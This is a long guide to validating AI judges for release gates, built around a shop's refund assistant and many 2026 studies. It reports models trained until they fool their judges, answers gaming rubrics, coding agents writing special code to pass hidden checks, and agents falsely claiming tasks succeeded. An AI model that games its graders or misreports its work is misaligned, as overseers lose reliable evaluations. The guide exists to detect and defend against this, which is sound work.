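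The effect is common but doesn't appear in every run. With Gemma-3-12B in both roles, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no real change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. The effect can also appear without training. In a coding test, Zhou picked the program the judge rated highest from a pool. As the pool grew from one program to 16, the judge's overestimate of the share of selected programs that worked grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the true share only rose from 27% to 29%. A team that tries many prompts and ships the one the judge scores highest is selecting in much the same way.

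Open-ended answers have the same problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check its answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged the model to have newly satisfied, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge in training, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

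A judge can also apply its criteria correctly while the answers get worse, if the criteria leave out something important. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on checklists for medical advice. The model's score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. The same judge model scored both sets of criteria, so the difference came from the criteria themselves.

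### How large the gap can be

The gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on three quantities. Let $a$ be the system's accuracy, $T$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $F$ its false pass rate. The pass rate is:

$$p = aT + (1-a)F$$

Subtracting accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)F - a(1-T)$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that $F$ and $T$ are both 1. It then equals $1-a$, the share of wrong answers.

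| Task and model | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths without reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Maths without reasoning, Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Maths with reasoning, Qwen3-4B | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Common misconceptions, Qwen3-4B | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The ceiling is mostly arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 100%, although Zhou presents it as a prediction that experiments could refute. The more informative result is that the gap came close to the ceiling when accuracy was low. When accuracy was high, the gap was small or negative. A negative gap means the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

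A judge can miss most errors and still have a small gap if few answers are wrong. In the third row, there were few wrong answers after training, but the judge still accepted 54% of them. The judge in the earlier example, which passed all 95 good answers and all 5 bad ones, would have a gap of only five percentage points.

### Why adding judges did not solve the problem

Requiring several judges to agree gave little protection in Zhou's experiment, although an answer that fools one judge may not fool another. Zhou had judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families grade the trained model's answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. In the mildest of three runs, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. It accepted only about 64% of the right answers in that run, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Across the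 three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

Individually, the judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. Even if their errors had been independent, 47% of the wrong answers would have passed all three. The actual figure was 55% because the judges tended to make errors on the same answers.

Zhou explains the shared errors by assuming that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. For example, if three judges each accept 90% of convincing wrong answers and 30% of unconvincing ones, and half of the wrong answers are convincing, all three accept about 38% of the wrong answers. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, all three accept 73%. Changing the voting rule won't help much, because the same answers have become more acceptable to every judge.

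Training against the panel itself raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge, which was not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Judges share many errors even when nobody has optimised against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation $\bar\phi$ of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes for a panel of $k$ judges:

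$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, although nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, because the test deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about.

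This also limits what a team can learn by rescoring its product with a different judge. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) did so on 12 new tasks after tuning an agent's prompt. The improvement was 0.129 with a judge from another family, compared with 0.069 with the original judge's family. The gain was therefore not specific to one family of judges, but both judges could still have missed the same errors.

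### Having the judge answer first

The most effective remedy Zhou tested was *commit-first* judging. The judge must write down its own answer before comparing it with the system's, and it accepts the system's answer only if the two match. The system's answer can stay visible throughout.

When an ordinary prompt told the judge to solve the problem independently before scoring, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. With commit-first judging, it accepted 1.2%, about one answer in this small test. The judge's own answers were right 97% of the time, so with the ordinary prompt it often failed to use its ability to solve the problems, as GPT-4o did in the study by Krumdick and colleagues.

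Zhou attributes the whole difference to the commitment, but extra room to reason may also have helped in some of the experiments. In the runs with Gemma, the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments), while the ordinary judge was limited to 256.

A related method also prevented the problem during training. The judge solved each question without seeing the system's answer, and training rewarded the system only when the two answers matched. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This kept wrong answers from inflating the score, but the system's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

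Commit-first judging needs a judge that can do the task, as the hidden-solver model implies. On the coding test, it reduced the overestimate from 38 to 23 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B. It also needs answers that can be matched, so the shop could use it for refund amounts but not to decide whether a reply is warm enough.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

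Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the remedy on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run in 12 rounds, and the two best in each round became the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests that the selection process used, and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate set of hidden tests showed which programs worked. Gozel counted a program as wrongly approved if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

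Two of the four tasks were so easy that Sonnet solved them from the start. The table shows the other two, with results from two runs each.

| Task | Wrongly approved, ordinary judge | Wrongly approved, commit-first judge | Judge's own success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | 1 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | 0 |

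On the first task, many programs joined intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge described what the responsible line did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. Commit-first judging removed the problem because the judge's own program was correct.

On the second task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted badly formed durations, and selection then favoured programs with the same fault. In one run, the final programs passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same as the judge's program, while their average score was 0.99. The other run recovered to 95.8%. With the ordinary judge, both runs had ended with fully correct programs despite earlier wrong approvals, so on this task the remedy made the final programs worse.

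For the last column, Gozel asked the judge to attempt each task three times and ran the hidden tests on its answers, which cost about 15 pence for all four tasks. The results fit the failure on durations better than the success on intervals, because a judge that solves a task once in three attempts could easily have committed to a wrong answer on intervals too. Three attempts are too few for a reliable estimate, but at this price a team can afford many more.

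The probe also showed that a more expensive judge isn't always safer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task in all three attempts. As an ordinary judge in a single run, it wrongly approved only 4 of 96 programs.

Few teams are likely to get commit-first judging by default. Gozel examined 27 standard judge templates from eight widely used evaluation frameworks, including DeepEval, Ragas and MLflow. Three were for subjective tasks, where the method does not apply, and none of the other 24 used it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem step by step with the system's answer already in view, much like the instruction that failed in the maths experiment. Gozel used a copied typing error to trace all nine to a single prompt.

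This does not make all 24 templates weak. Thirteen give the judge a reference answer, and a correct reference is usually better than the judge's own answer. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges, but the templates are public, so anyone can check them.

### Keep a check that nobody tunes against

In all of these experiments, the researchers found the problem with something that had played no part in selection, such as an answer key or hidden tests. A release gate needs a similar *hidden check*, which is a set of cases with trusted verdicts that nobody uses to choose prompts, models or judge instructions. The shop could set aside 200 customer questions, have staff work out the correct deadlines and refunds, and test each version on them only when it is ready to ship. If the judge's pass rate rises from one version to the next but accuracy on the hidden questions does not,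 the shop should not trust the improvement.

The hidden check needs a source of truth independent of the judge, such as code, answers that people have verified or expert review. If the same judge grades new questions without the correct answers, it will make the same errors on them.

The hidden cases should also test what customers need. In *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, coding agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests but scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as gaming. Some of it may reflect harder tests, but either way the visible score was a poor guide to whether the software worked.

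The shop should also keep its hidden questions out of the assistant's prompt and documents, and avoid questions that anyone could guess, such as the examples on its help page. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the hidden setting, and some models wrote special code for it, which let them pass the check without showing that their programs worked more generally. When Gallego removed that information and reran the experiment, the special code disappeared.

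A hidden check needs enough cases to be useful. In Wahi's largest test set, a prompt change raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The hidden gain amounts to only two cases, though Wahi regards the result as good evidence of a real improvement. Most of the other hidden sets had between four and eight cases, so one case could change the pass rate by 12.5 to 25 points.

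Even a large hidden test set becomes less reliable the more it is used. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, give three reasons: the best of several candidates is often ahead partly by luck, repeated testing creates more chances for a lucky result, and later candidates build on what earlier results revealed. They had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest land, over 200 rounds, and repeated the experiment 30 times for each of two test-set sizes. With common selection rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

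Their own method accepted no false improvements in these runs. The system proposing changes receives only an accept or reject decision for each one, with no scores, and the method requires stronger evidence as decisions accumulate. It compares two versions only on the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the shop tests one new version at a time and wants at most a 5% risk of ever accepting a false improvement. By the method's formula, the first version could pass with seven wins and no losses on such cases. If the shop had already accepted three versions, the tenth would need 22 wins and no losses.

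In the experiment, the stricter rule produced a final program about as good as the one from the simplest selection rule, although the simplest rule had accepted 75 false improvements across 30 runs with the smaller test set. Those mistakes did little lasting harm to a program that classifies land, but a shop has to honour or retract every wrong refund promise that customers receive from a bad release.

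## How should a team validate a judge before trusting it with a release?

Before a judge can block or approve a release, a team needs to know how many bad outputs it accepts and how many good ones it rejects, on the kind of output the gate will grade. If the online shop wants a judge to check the refund deadlines and amounts in its assistant's replies, the shop has to collect replies, have people label them, compare the labels with the judge's verdicts, and work out how precise the resulting error rates are.

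### Start with the decision

A team should write down its release rule before it collects any labels, for example "A version ships only if at least 95% of its refund replies are correct." The rule determines how good the judge has to be, because a judge that can distinguish a version with 80% correct replies from one with 95% may not be able to distinguish 93% from 95%.

The shop also needs to decide how much each kind of error matters. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Build an expert judge*, uses an app that writes company slogans as its example. The guide aims to catch every toxic slogan, even if the judge flags some harmless ones, because a false alarm causes only a short delay or a human review. When the judge checks whether a slogan suits the brand, the guide treats the two errors as equally serious. The shop could allow very few false passes on refund deadlines but more on tone.

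The team should finalize the judge's prompt before testing it, because adding rules can change how the judge applies the existing ones. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on a single rule with their verdicts on a larger set containing it. One response said that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all of OpenAI's Model Spec, which includes the rule. When verdicts were inconsistent, the judge was almost always more lenient with the larger set, and inconsistency grew with the number of rules. If the shop tests its deadline rule alone and then adds 20 others to the prompt, the real false pass rate will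 probably be higher than the measured one.

### Use outputs like those the gate will grade

The shop may already have thousands of rated replies that its support staff wrote. Testing the judge on them would take little work, but a judge that does well on people's writing can do worse on a model's.

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, found signs of this in answers to German law exams. For each of 15 tasks, they took one answer written by a person unaided, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five and an AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each answer without knowing who had written it. The person who set the task also graded the answers.

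The researchers then used a *replacement test* to check whether the judge could stand in for a human reviewer. The test measures how closely the judge and each reviewer agree with the task creator's grades, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. The judge passes if it matches or beats at least half of the reviewers. It passed on human-written answers, where it matched or beat three of the five reviewers (a score of 0.60), but failed on model-written answers, where it matched or beat none (0.00).

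The contrast is less certain than these scores suggest. With five reviewers, the score can only move in steps of 0.20, and the 95% interval around 0.60 ran from 0.15 to 0.95. The judge also gets credit for matching a reviewer only if the result is statistically significant, which is hard to reach when each reviewer graded only about nine model-written answers on average. But scores fell for all six judges tested, and GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the blind reviewers was also lower on model-written answers (0.64 against 0.76). The shop should therefore test its judge on the assistant's own replies to real customer questions.

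### Find enough failures

If 5% of the assistant's refund replies are wrong, the shop would have to label about 600 random replies to find 30 bad ones. It can find more by adding replies that customers complained about or staff corrected, and mistakes by earlier versions. It can also make bad replies by changing the deadline in good ones, although such mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

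Adding failures changes raw agreement and kappa, but it does not distort the false pass rate if the added failures are about as hard to detect as those the assistant normally makes. A set built mainly from replies the judge has already rejected would be too easy, because it would leave out the errors the judge misses.

The judge's verdicts can still help the shop decide what to label. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample grouped by automatic score, and adding more complicated corrections only if they are worth the extra effort. In an invented example, the judge grades 1,000 replies, and staff label every reply it rejected and a random 100 of those it accepted.

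| Judge's verdict | Replies | Labelled | Bad among those labelled | Estimated bad replies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Accepted | 900 | 100 | 4 | 36 |

Each labelled reply in the second row represents nine replies, so the judge accepted an estimated 36 of 96 bad replies, a false pass rate of 38%. Without this weighting, the shop would count 4 misses among 64 bad replies and report 6%. The 38% estimate is rough because it is based on only four misses, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

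A team may also want separate test sets for false alarms and serious failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, tested 21 judges that monitor its products. Only 0.6% of the judges' flags had been correct. The company used one synthetic set to measure how often the judges flagged cases and another to check that they still caught the worst failures. It then changed some judge models, softened the rubrics and required repeated runs to agree before flagging a case. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and all 21 judges caught every failure in the second set. That set contained only egregious failures, so the result does not show how many subtle ones the judges miss.

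### Label independently

The people who label the replies need to know the subject. For the shop, that means staff who apply the returns policy every day. The Chrome guide recommends that they first agree on a rubric, then label each output pass or fail and write down why. One expert is enough to start, two can reveal disagreements, and three can settle them by majority. If the experts' kappa is below 0.61, the guide advises revising the rubric before testing the judge. A team with only one expert can have that person relabel a random 10% of the outputs a week later without seeing the earlier labels.

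The guide also suggests saving time by having a language model draft the labels for experts to correct. This is risky when the labels will be used to test a judge, because experts may overlook the model's mistakes, and a similar judge that repeats those mistakes would then be marked correct. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts grade independently and never see the judge's scores.

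Some subjects need more expert labels than others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts replacing human ratings when the stakes are low and the quality being measured is well defined, but it still treats expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

### How many labels?

The shop will use some labels to improve the judge's prompt, so it needs a separate *held-out* set for the final test. Replies to the same customer question should all go into the same set, or the judge's prompt may contain an example nearly identical to a test case.

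The Chrome guide suggests 30 to 50 labelled outputs for improving the judge and 15 to 20 new ones for the final test. These samples are large enough to reveal an unclear rubric but too small to measure a false pass rate. If two of 20 test outputs are bad, a judge that misses 40% of bad outputs still has a 36% chance of catching both. The guide also recommends resampling the labelled set ten times to check that good scores are not luck. But if the judge caught every bad output in the set, resampling can't reveal that this was luck, because no resample will contain a miss.

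When a judge catches every failure in a test, the *rule of three* gives a quick estimate of how high its false pass rate could still be. A judge with a false pass rate of $r$, meaning it misses a share $r$ of failures, catches all $n$ failures in a test with probability $(1-r)^n$. The largest $r$ that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time is about $3/n$. The false pass rate could therefore still be about 10% after no misses on 30 labelled failures, or about 1% after no misses on 300.

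| Labelled failures | Highest plausible false pass rate if the judge misses none | 95% interval if it misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 25% to 58% |
| 100 | 3% | 31% to 50% |
| 300 | 1% | 35% to 46% |

These figures use only the bad outputs. The shop does the same calculation with the good outputs to get the false alarm rate. It should report both rates with their intervals, for example "12 of 30 bad replies accepted (40%, interval 25% to 58%)".

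### Correct the pass rate

With both error rates, the shop can estimate the share of replies that are really correct. Let $a$ be that share, $A$ the false alarm rate and $F$ the false pass rate. The pass-rate formula from the previous section, with $1-A$ as the share of correct replies accepted, becomes:

$$p = a(1-A) + (1-a)F = F + a(1-A-F)$$

Solving for $a$ gives the corrected pass rate:

$$a = \frac{p - F}{1 - A - F}$$

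Statisticians Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI judges.

Suppose the shop's judge has a false alarm rate of 3% and a false pass rate of 40%.

| Replies that are really correct | Replies that the judge passes |
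|---|---|
| 95% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 91.3% |
| 85% | 88.5% |

If true quality falls from 95% to 85%, the number of wrong replies triples, but the observed pass rate falls by less than six points. A gate that blocks a release only when the pass rate falls by six points or more would let this version ship. Applying the correction to the last row gives (0.8845 − 0.40) / 0.57, which is 85%.

The judge's raw pass rate is slightly too low in the first row and too high in the others. Lee and colleagues explain that false alarms affect the pass rate more than false passes do when most outputs are good, and less when many are bad. For this judge, the two cancel out when 93% of replies are correct.

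The denominator is Youden's J. If J is zero, the judge accepts good and bad replies at the same rate and the formula does not work. If J is small, the correction greatly magnifies any error in the measured rates. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% means that either chance has affected the result or the error rates no longer apply. For example, the shop's judge should never pass more than 97% of replies, so an observed rate of 98% gives a corrected rate of 102%.

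Using labelled data to correct for judges' bias can work better than adding more judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* used five labelled datasets to estimate each judge's bias. With this correction, the largest error in estimating a model's quality was 1.2 percentage points, half that of the best combination of 14 judges.

### Allow for uncertain error rates

The corrected rate is less precise than it looks, because the shop has only estimated $A$ and $F$. If it labels $m_g$ good and $m_b$ bad replies, and the judge grades $n$ others, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is:

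$$\frac{1}{(1-A-F)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-a)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{m_b} + a^2\,\frac{A(1-A)}{m_g}\right]$$

The three terms in the brackets come from the limited number of replies the judge graded, uncertainty in the false pass rate, and uncertainty in the false alarm rate. Dividing by J squared then roughly triples the total in this case.

Suppose the judge passes 88.5% of 1,000 replies. If the shop knew both error rates exactly, the 95% interval for true quality would run from about 82% to 88%. If it had estimated them from 100 good and 100 bad replies, the interval would run from about 79% to 93%, using a version of the formula that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples. Even if the judge graded a million replies, the interval with those same estimates would still be about six points either way, because the extra verdicts don't measure how often the judge is wrong.

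Most of the uncertainty from the labels comes from the false alarm rate. That rate is small, but it applies to the 85% of replies that are correct, and three false alarms among 100 good replies are consistent with a true rate from 1% to 8%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad outputs first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In this example, the best split for correcting the pass rate would be about two good replies for every bad one. A team that mainly wants to know its false pass rate would still need many bad replies.

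### Check the error rates for each version

If a team assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same across versions, it can measure them once and estimate the difference between two versions by dividing the observed difference by J. An observed fall of 5.7 points then becomes an estimated fall of 10. Reusing the error rates also makes the comparison more precise, because any mistake in them affects both versions similarly. With 1,000 replies from each version and the same 200 labels, the interval for the fall would be roughly 5 to 15 points.

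But the judge may make different errors on different versions. Suppose the old assistant is right 90% of the time and the new one 85% of the time, but the new one's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge accepts 60% of them instead of 40%. The judge then passes 91.3% of the old assistant's answers and 91.5% of the new one's. If the shop corrects both rates using the old assistant's 40% false pass rate, it estimates accuracies of 90.0% and 90.3%, and the worse version appears slightly better.

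Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem with real judges. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Mistral Large had nearly as large a gap (0.38 against 0.09), so a judge's difficulty with its own model family does not fully explain the gap. In one case, using the same error rates for both models made the better model appear worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. The judges' error rates were more similar on mathematics, and the corrected estimates there were more dependable.

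Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and an interval for the difference between models. The models should not share error rates if that interval excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if it includes zero, because a small sample may not reveal a real difference. The shop therefore needs to label some replies from each new version, at least until it has seen its judge's error rates stay stable.

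Error rates can also vary by topic or type of reply. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes Bayesian regression models for studying this variation in automated graders.

### Combine a few labels with many verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is another way to correct a judge's overall pass rate. The judge grades a large set of outputs, people label a small random sample, and the team adjusts the pass rate using the difference between the judge's grades and the human labels on that sample.

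For example, a judge passes 88% of 5,000 unlabelled replies. On another 200 replies chosen at random, it passes 91% and staff pass 87%. The judge's pass rate on the sample is four points too high, so the corrected rate for the large set is 84%. The staff labels alone would have given 87%, but the judge's higher pass rate on the 200 replies suggests that they were slightly better than the 5,000.

If the judge is poor, this correction can be less precise than using the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ takes a weighted average of the corrected and labels-only estimates, giving the judge less weight when its verdicts do not follow the labels closely. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained fairly reliable when the judge's error rates differed between models, because it used labels for each model's own outputs.

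PPI needs a representative sample, so the shop can't use the set it added failures to unless it adjusts for how it chose them. In a set of 100 good and 100 bad replies, 50% are correct, but the shop's judge would pass 68.5%. Subtracting that 18.5-point difference from an observed pass rate of 88.5% would give 70%, when the true figure is 85%. Choosing which outputs to label based on earlier results can also cause problems. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume outputs aren't chosen this way, although some newer methods allow for it.

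### How many labels a judge can save

PPI cannot make up for a weak judge, however many outputs the judge grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that a judge whose verdicts have correlation $\rho$ with the true labels can reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by at most a fraction $\rho^2$. No other unbiased method does better without modelling how verdicts and labels depend on the particular question.

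Their main result covers cases where the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, meaning that the judge's verdicts match the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the model's outputs are right. In that case $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half, so the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

The earlier judge that passes every reply helps explain this limit. Its agreement with the labels equals the assistant's accuracy, even though it contributes no information. A judge with no higher agreement may catch some bad replies, but it wrongly fails at least as many good ones.

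The shop's judge has 3% false alarms and 40% false passes. When 95% of replies are correct, it agrees with the labels slightly more than 95% of the time, which puts it just outside the theorem's condition. But by the same formula, it could save only 28% of the labels. A judge with 1% false alarms and 5% false passes could save up to 78%. A judge given the returns policy might reach that level.

In experiments on MT-Bench and the multiple-choice test MMLU, Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Those models are from 2024, but the theorem does not depend on which models a team uses.

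They also show why high agreement is not enough for comparing versions. A judge that agrees with the labels 95% of the time could overstate one version's quality by five percentage points and understate another's by five. Without knowing more about the judge's errors, a team could rely on its ranking only if the versions differed by more than ten points.

### Google's audit method

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes its three parts:

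1. Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. Google takes large swings as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous.
2. Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
3. Use several judges. Separate judges can each score one criterion, and at least two different models can grade the same output, so that disagreements reveal problems.

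Only the second part tests whether the verdicts are right. Google suggests that comparing models can help a team notice, without immediate human review, that its evaluation is getting worse. That works if one judge changes and the other does not, but two judges that accept the same wrong replies will keep agreeing. Since kappa also falls when failures are rare, the shop should report the two error rates alongside it.

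### What screening without labels can do

Checks that need no labels can still eliminate bad judges before experts spend time on them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test suite called SAGE that checks whether a judge's preferences between pairs of answers are stable and whether they form a consistent order. If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, it cannot be ranking the answers on a single scale of quality. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass both checks.

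DeShong and colleagues developed a longer screening process and tested it on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five judges scored two small models on seven measures. The researchers looked for missing or constant scores, compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones, tested whether judges favoured related models, and checked whether the choice of coach depended on the judge.

The process found that some of one coach's replies had been cut off, which affected its scores, and that one commercial judge had flagged invented facts that no other judge reported. Screening could not establish whether that judge was wrong or was the only one to notice a real problem.

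Two of the local judges passed the comparison on six of the seven measures. Passing meant only that the researchers could not distinguish a local judge's agreement with the commercial judges from the commercial judges' agreement with each other. A small or noisy sample makes passing easier, and the commercial judges could also be wrong. No dental hygiene expert had graded the replies, and DeShong and colleagues describe the process as a way to choose candidates for expert review. The shop could use similar checks to narrow ten candidate judges to two or three, then have its staff label replies to find out which of those judges catches wrong refund promises.

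## How should the gate be built around these failures?

Validation gives the online shop its judge's error rates, but the gate's design determines how those errors affect releases. The same judge can delay nearly every good release or almost none, depending on which requirements it checks and what happens when it rejects a reply.

### Choosing a checker for each requirement

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, AI judges where it isn't, and people mainly to validate the judges. The table applies this to the shop's support assistant, but gives people a larger role when a mistake would be serious.

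| Requirement | Checker | What the checker sees | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | Parser | Reply | Blocks the release |
| Exact refund amount and deadline | Program | Reply's data fields, order and refund rules | Blocks the release |
| Refund issued when the reply promises one | Program | Payment record | Blocks the release |
| Policy claims in the text | Source-grounded judge | Reply, order date and policy in force | Staff check it, and a confirmed error blocks |
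| Polite tone | Judge with a narrow yes-or-no rubric | Customer's message and reply | Prompts review, and blocks only if staff confirm a clear decline |
| Clarity compared with the current version | Pairwise judge, in both orders | Both replies | Prompts review |
| Injuries, legal threats and suspected fraud | Staff | Whole conversation | Blocks the release |
| Cases where judges disagree or answer "unknown" | Staff | Everything the judges saw | Staff decide |

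A program can check exact values only if it can find them. The shop could have the assistant put the amount and deadline in separate JSON fields, next to the text that the customer reads. The program would calculate both values from the order and compare them with the fields. The text could still contradict the fields, so the judge should also check that the two match, which is an easy comparison.

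The payment record matters because an assistant can report a refund that it never issued. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well judges detect false claims of success by AI agents. On one benchmark, the best judge caught only 13% of the false claims when it flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious. A simple text classifier caught 72% at the same flag rate, though half of its flags were false alarms. The shop can avoid the problem by checking the payment record.

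Before a program can block releases automatically, the shop should test it too, by running it on replies that staff know are right. Anthropic describes a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the correct answer was listed as "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and tasks, and with a less restrictive setup.

Anthropic and *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, from Chrome for Developers, both recommend a separate judge for each criterion. In the Chrome example, one judge checks only whether a slogan suits the brand, and another checks whether it is offensive. The first passes "Lift big or be a loser" for an aggressive gym brand, despite the insult. This works only if the slogan must pass both judges. Likewise, the shop's tone judge should pass a warm reply with the wrong deadline, and the policy judge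 should reject it.

Judges with different inputs can find different faults. Raja (2026), in *LLM Evaluation*, describes checking articles with one judge that saw only the finished page and another that also had the source files. After the first judge passed an article about coding agents, the second raised eight objections. One was that what the article called a "cap" on running programs only limited when new ones could start. Raja had no human labels, so the records don't show how accurate either judge was.

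### Sending disputed cases to people

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes a gate that uses disagreement to decide which cases need a person. The system turns questions into database queries, and its original judge was gpt-4o-mini. On a random sample, the judge's kappa against human labels was only 0.42. It often rejected queries because their results contained unfamiliar but valid codes, such as "E" and "z".

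Combining this judge with a stronger one did not help. When they disagreed, the stronger judge was right in 142 of 154 cases, so the weaker one mostly added mistakes. For important runs, the team now uses three stronger judges. If all three agree, their verdict stands. People decide the remaining cases, about 10% of the total. Kappa was 0.79 on the cases the judges settled, compared with 0.73 when a majority vote decided every case. The judges themselves were no better, and kappa was higher because the cases they disagreed on went to people.

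Unanimous judges can still be wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a specialised judge made 84 high-confidence errors, and the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of them. The shop should therefore have staff read its injury and fraud cases even when every judge agrees. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends judges for screening and regression tests, but not for final approval of high-stakes decisions.

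### How small errors add up

Say the shop tests 400 replies, and its judge wrongly rejects 0.5% of good ones. If a single rejection blocks the release, a faultless version ships only if the judge accepts all 400 replies. With independent errors, the probability is:

$$0.995^{400} \approx 0.13$$

The gate would therefore stop about 87% of faultless releases. For the gate to stop only 5%, the judge could wrongly reject no more than about one good reply in 7,800. By the rule of three, to be confident of that rate, the shop would need to test the judge on more than 23,000 replies labelled good and see it reject none.

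Other rules make much better use of the same judge. The next table assumes that the judge also accepts 40% of wrong replies, that the current version has no faults, and that staff make no mistakes when they check a rejection.

| Rule for blocking | Faultless releases blocked | Releases with 4 wrong replies blocked | Releases with 20 wrong replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rejection | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
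| Six or more rejections | 2% | 24% | Over 99% |
| At least five more rejections than the current version | 1% | 17% | 99% |
| Any rejection that staff confirm | 0% | 97% | Over 99% |

Staff confirmation works best here because the shop wants to catch even one error in a refund promise, and staff can settle each case quickly. They would read only about two rejected replies for a faultless release and four or five for a release with four wrong replies.

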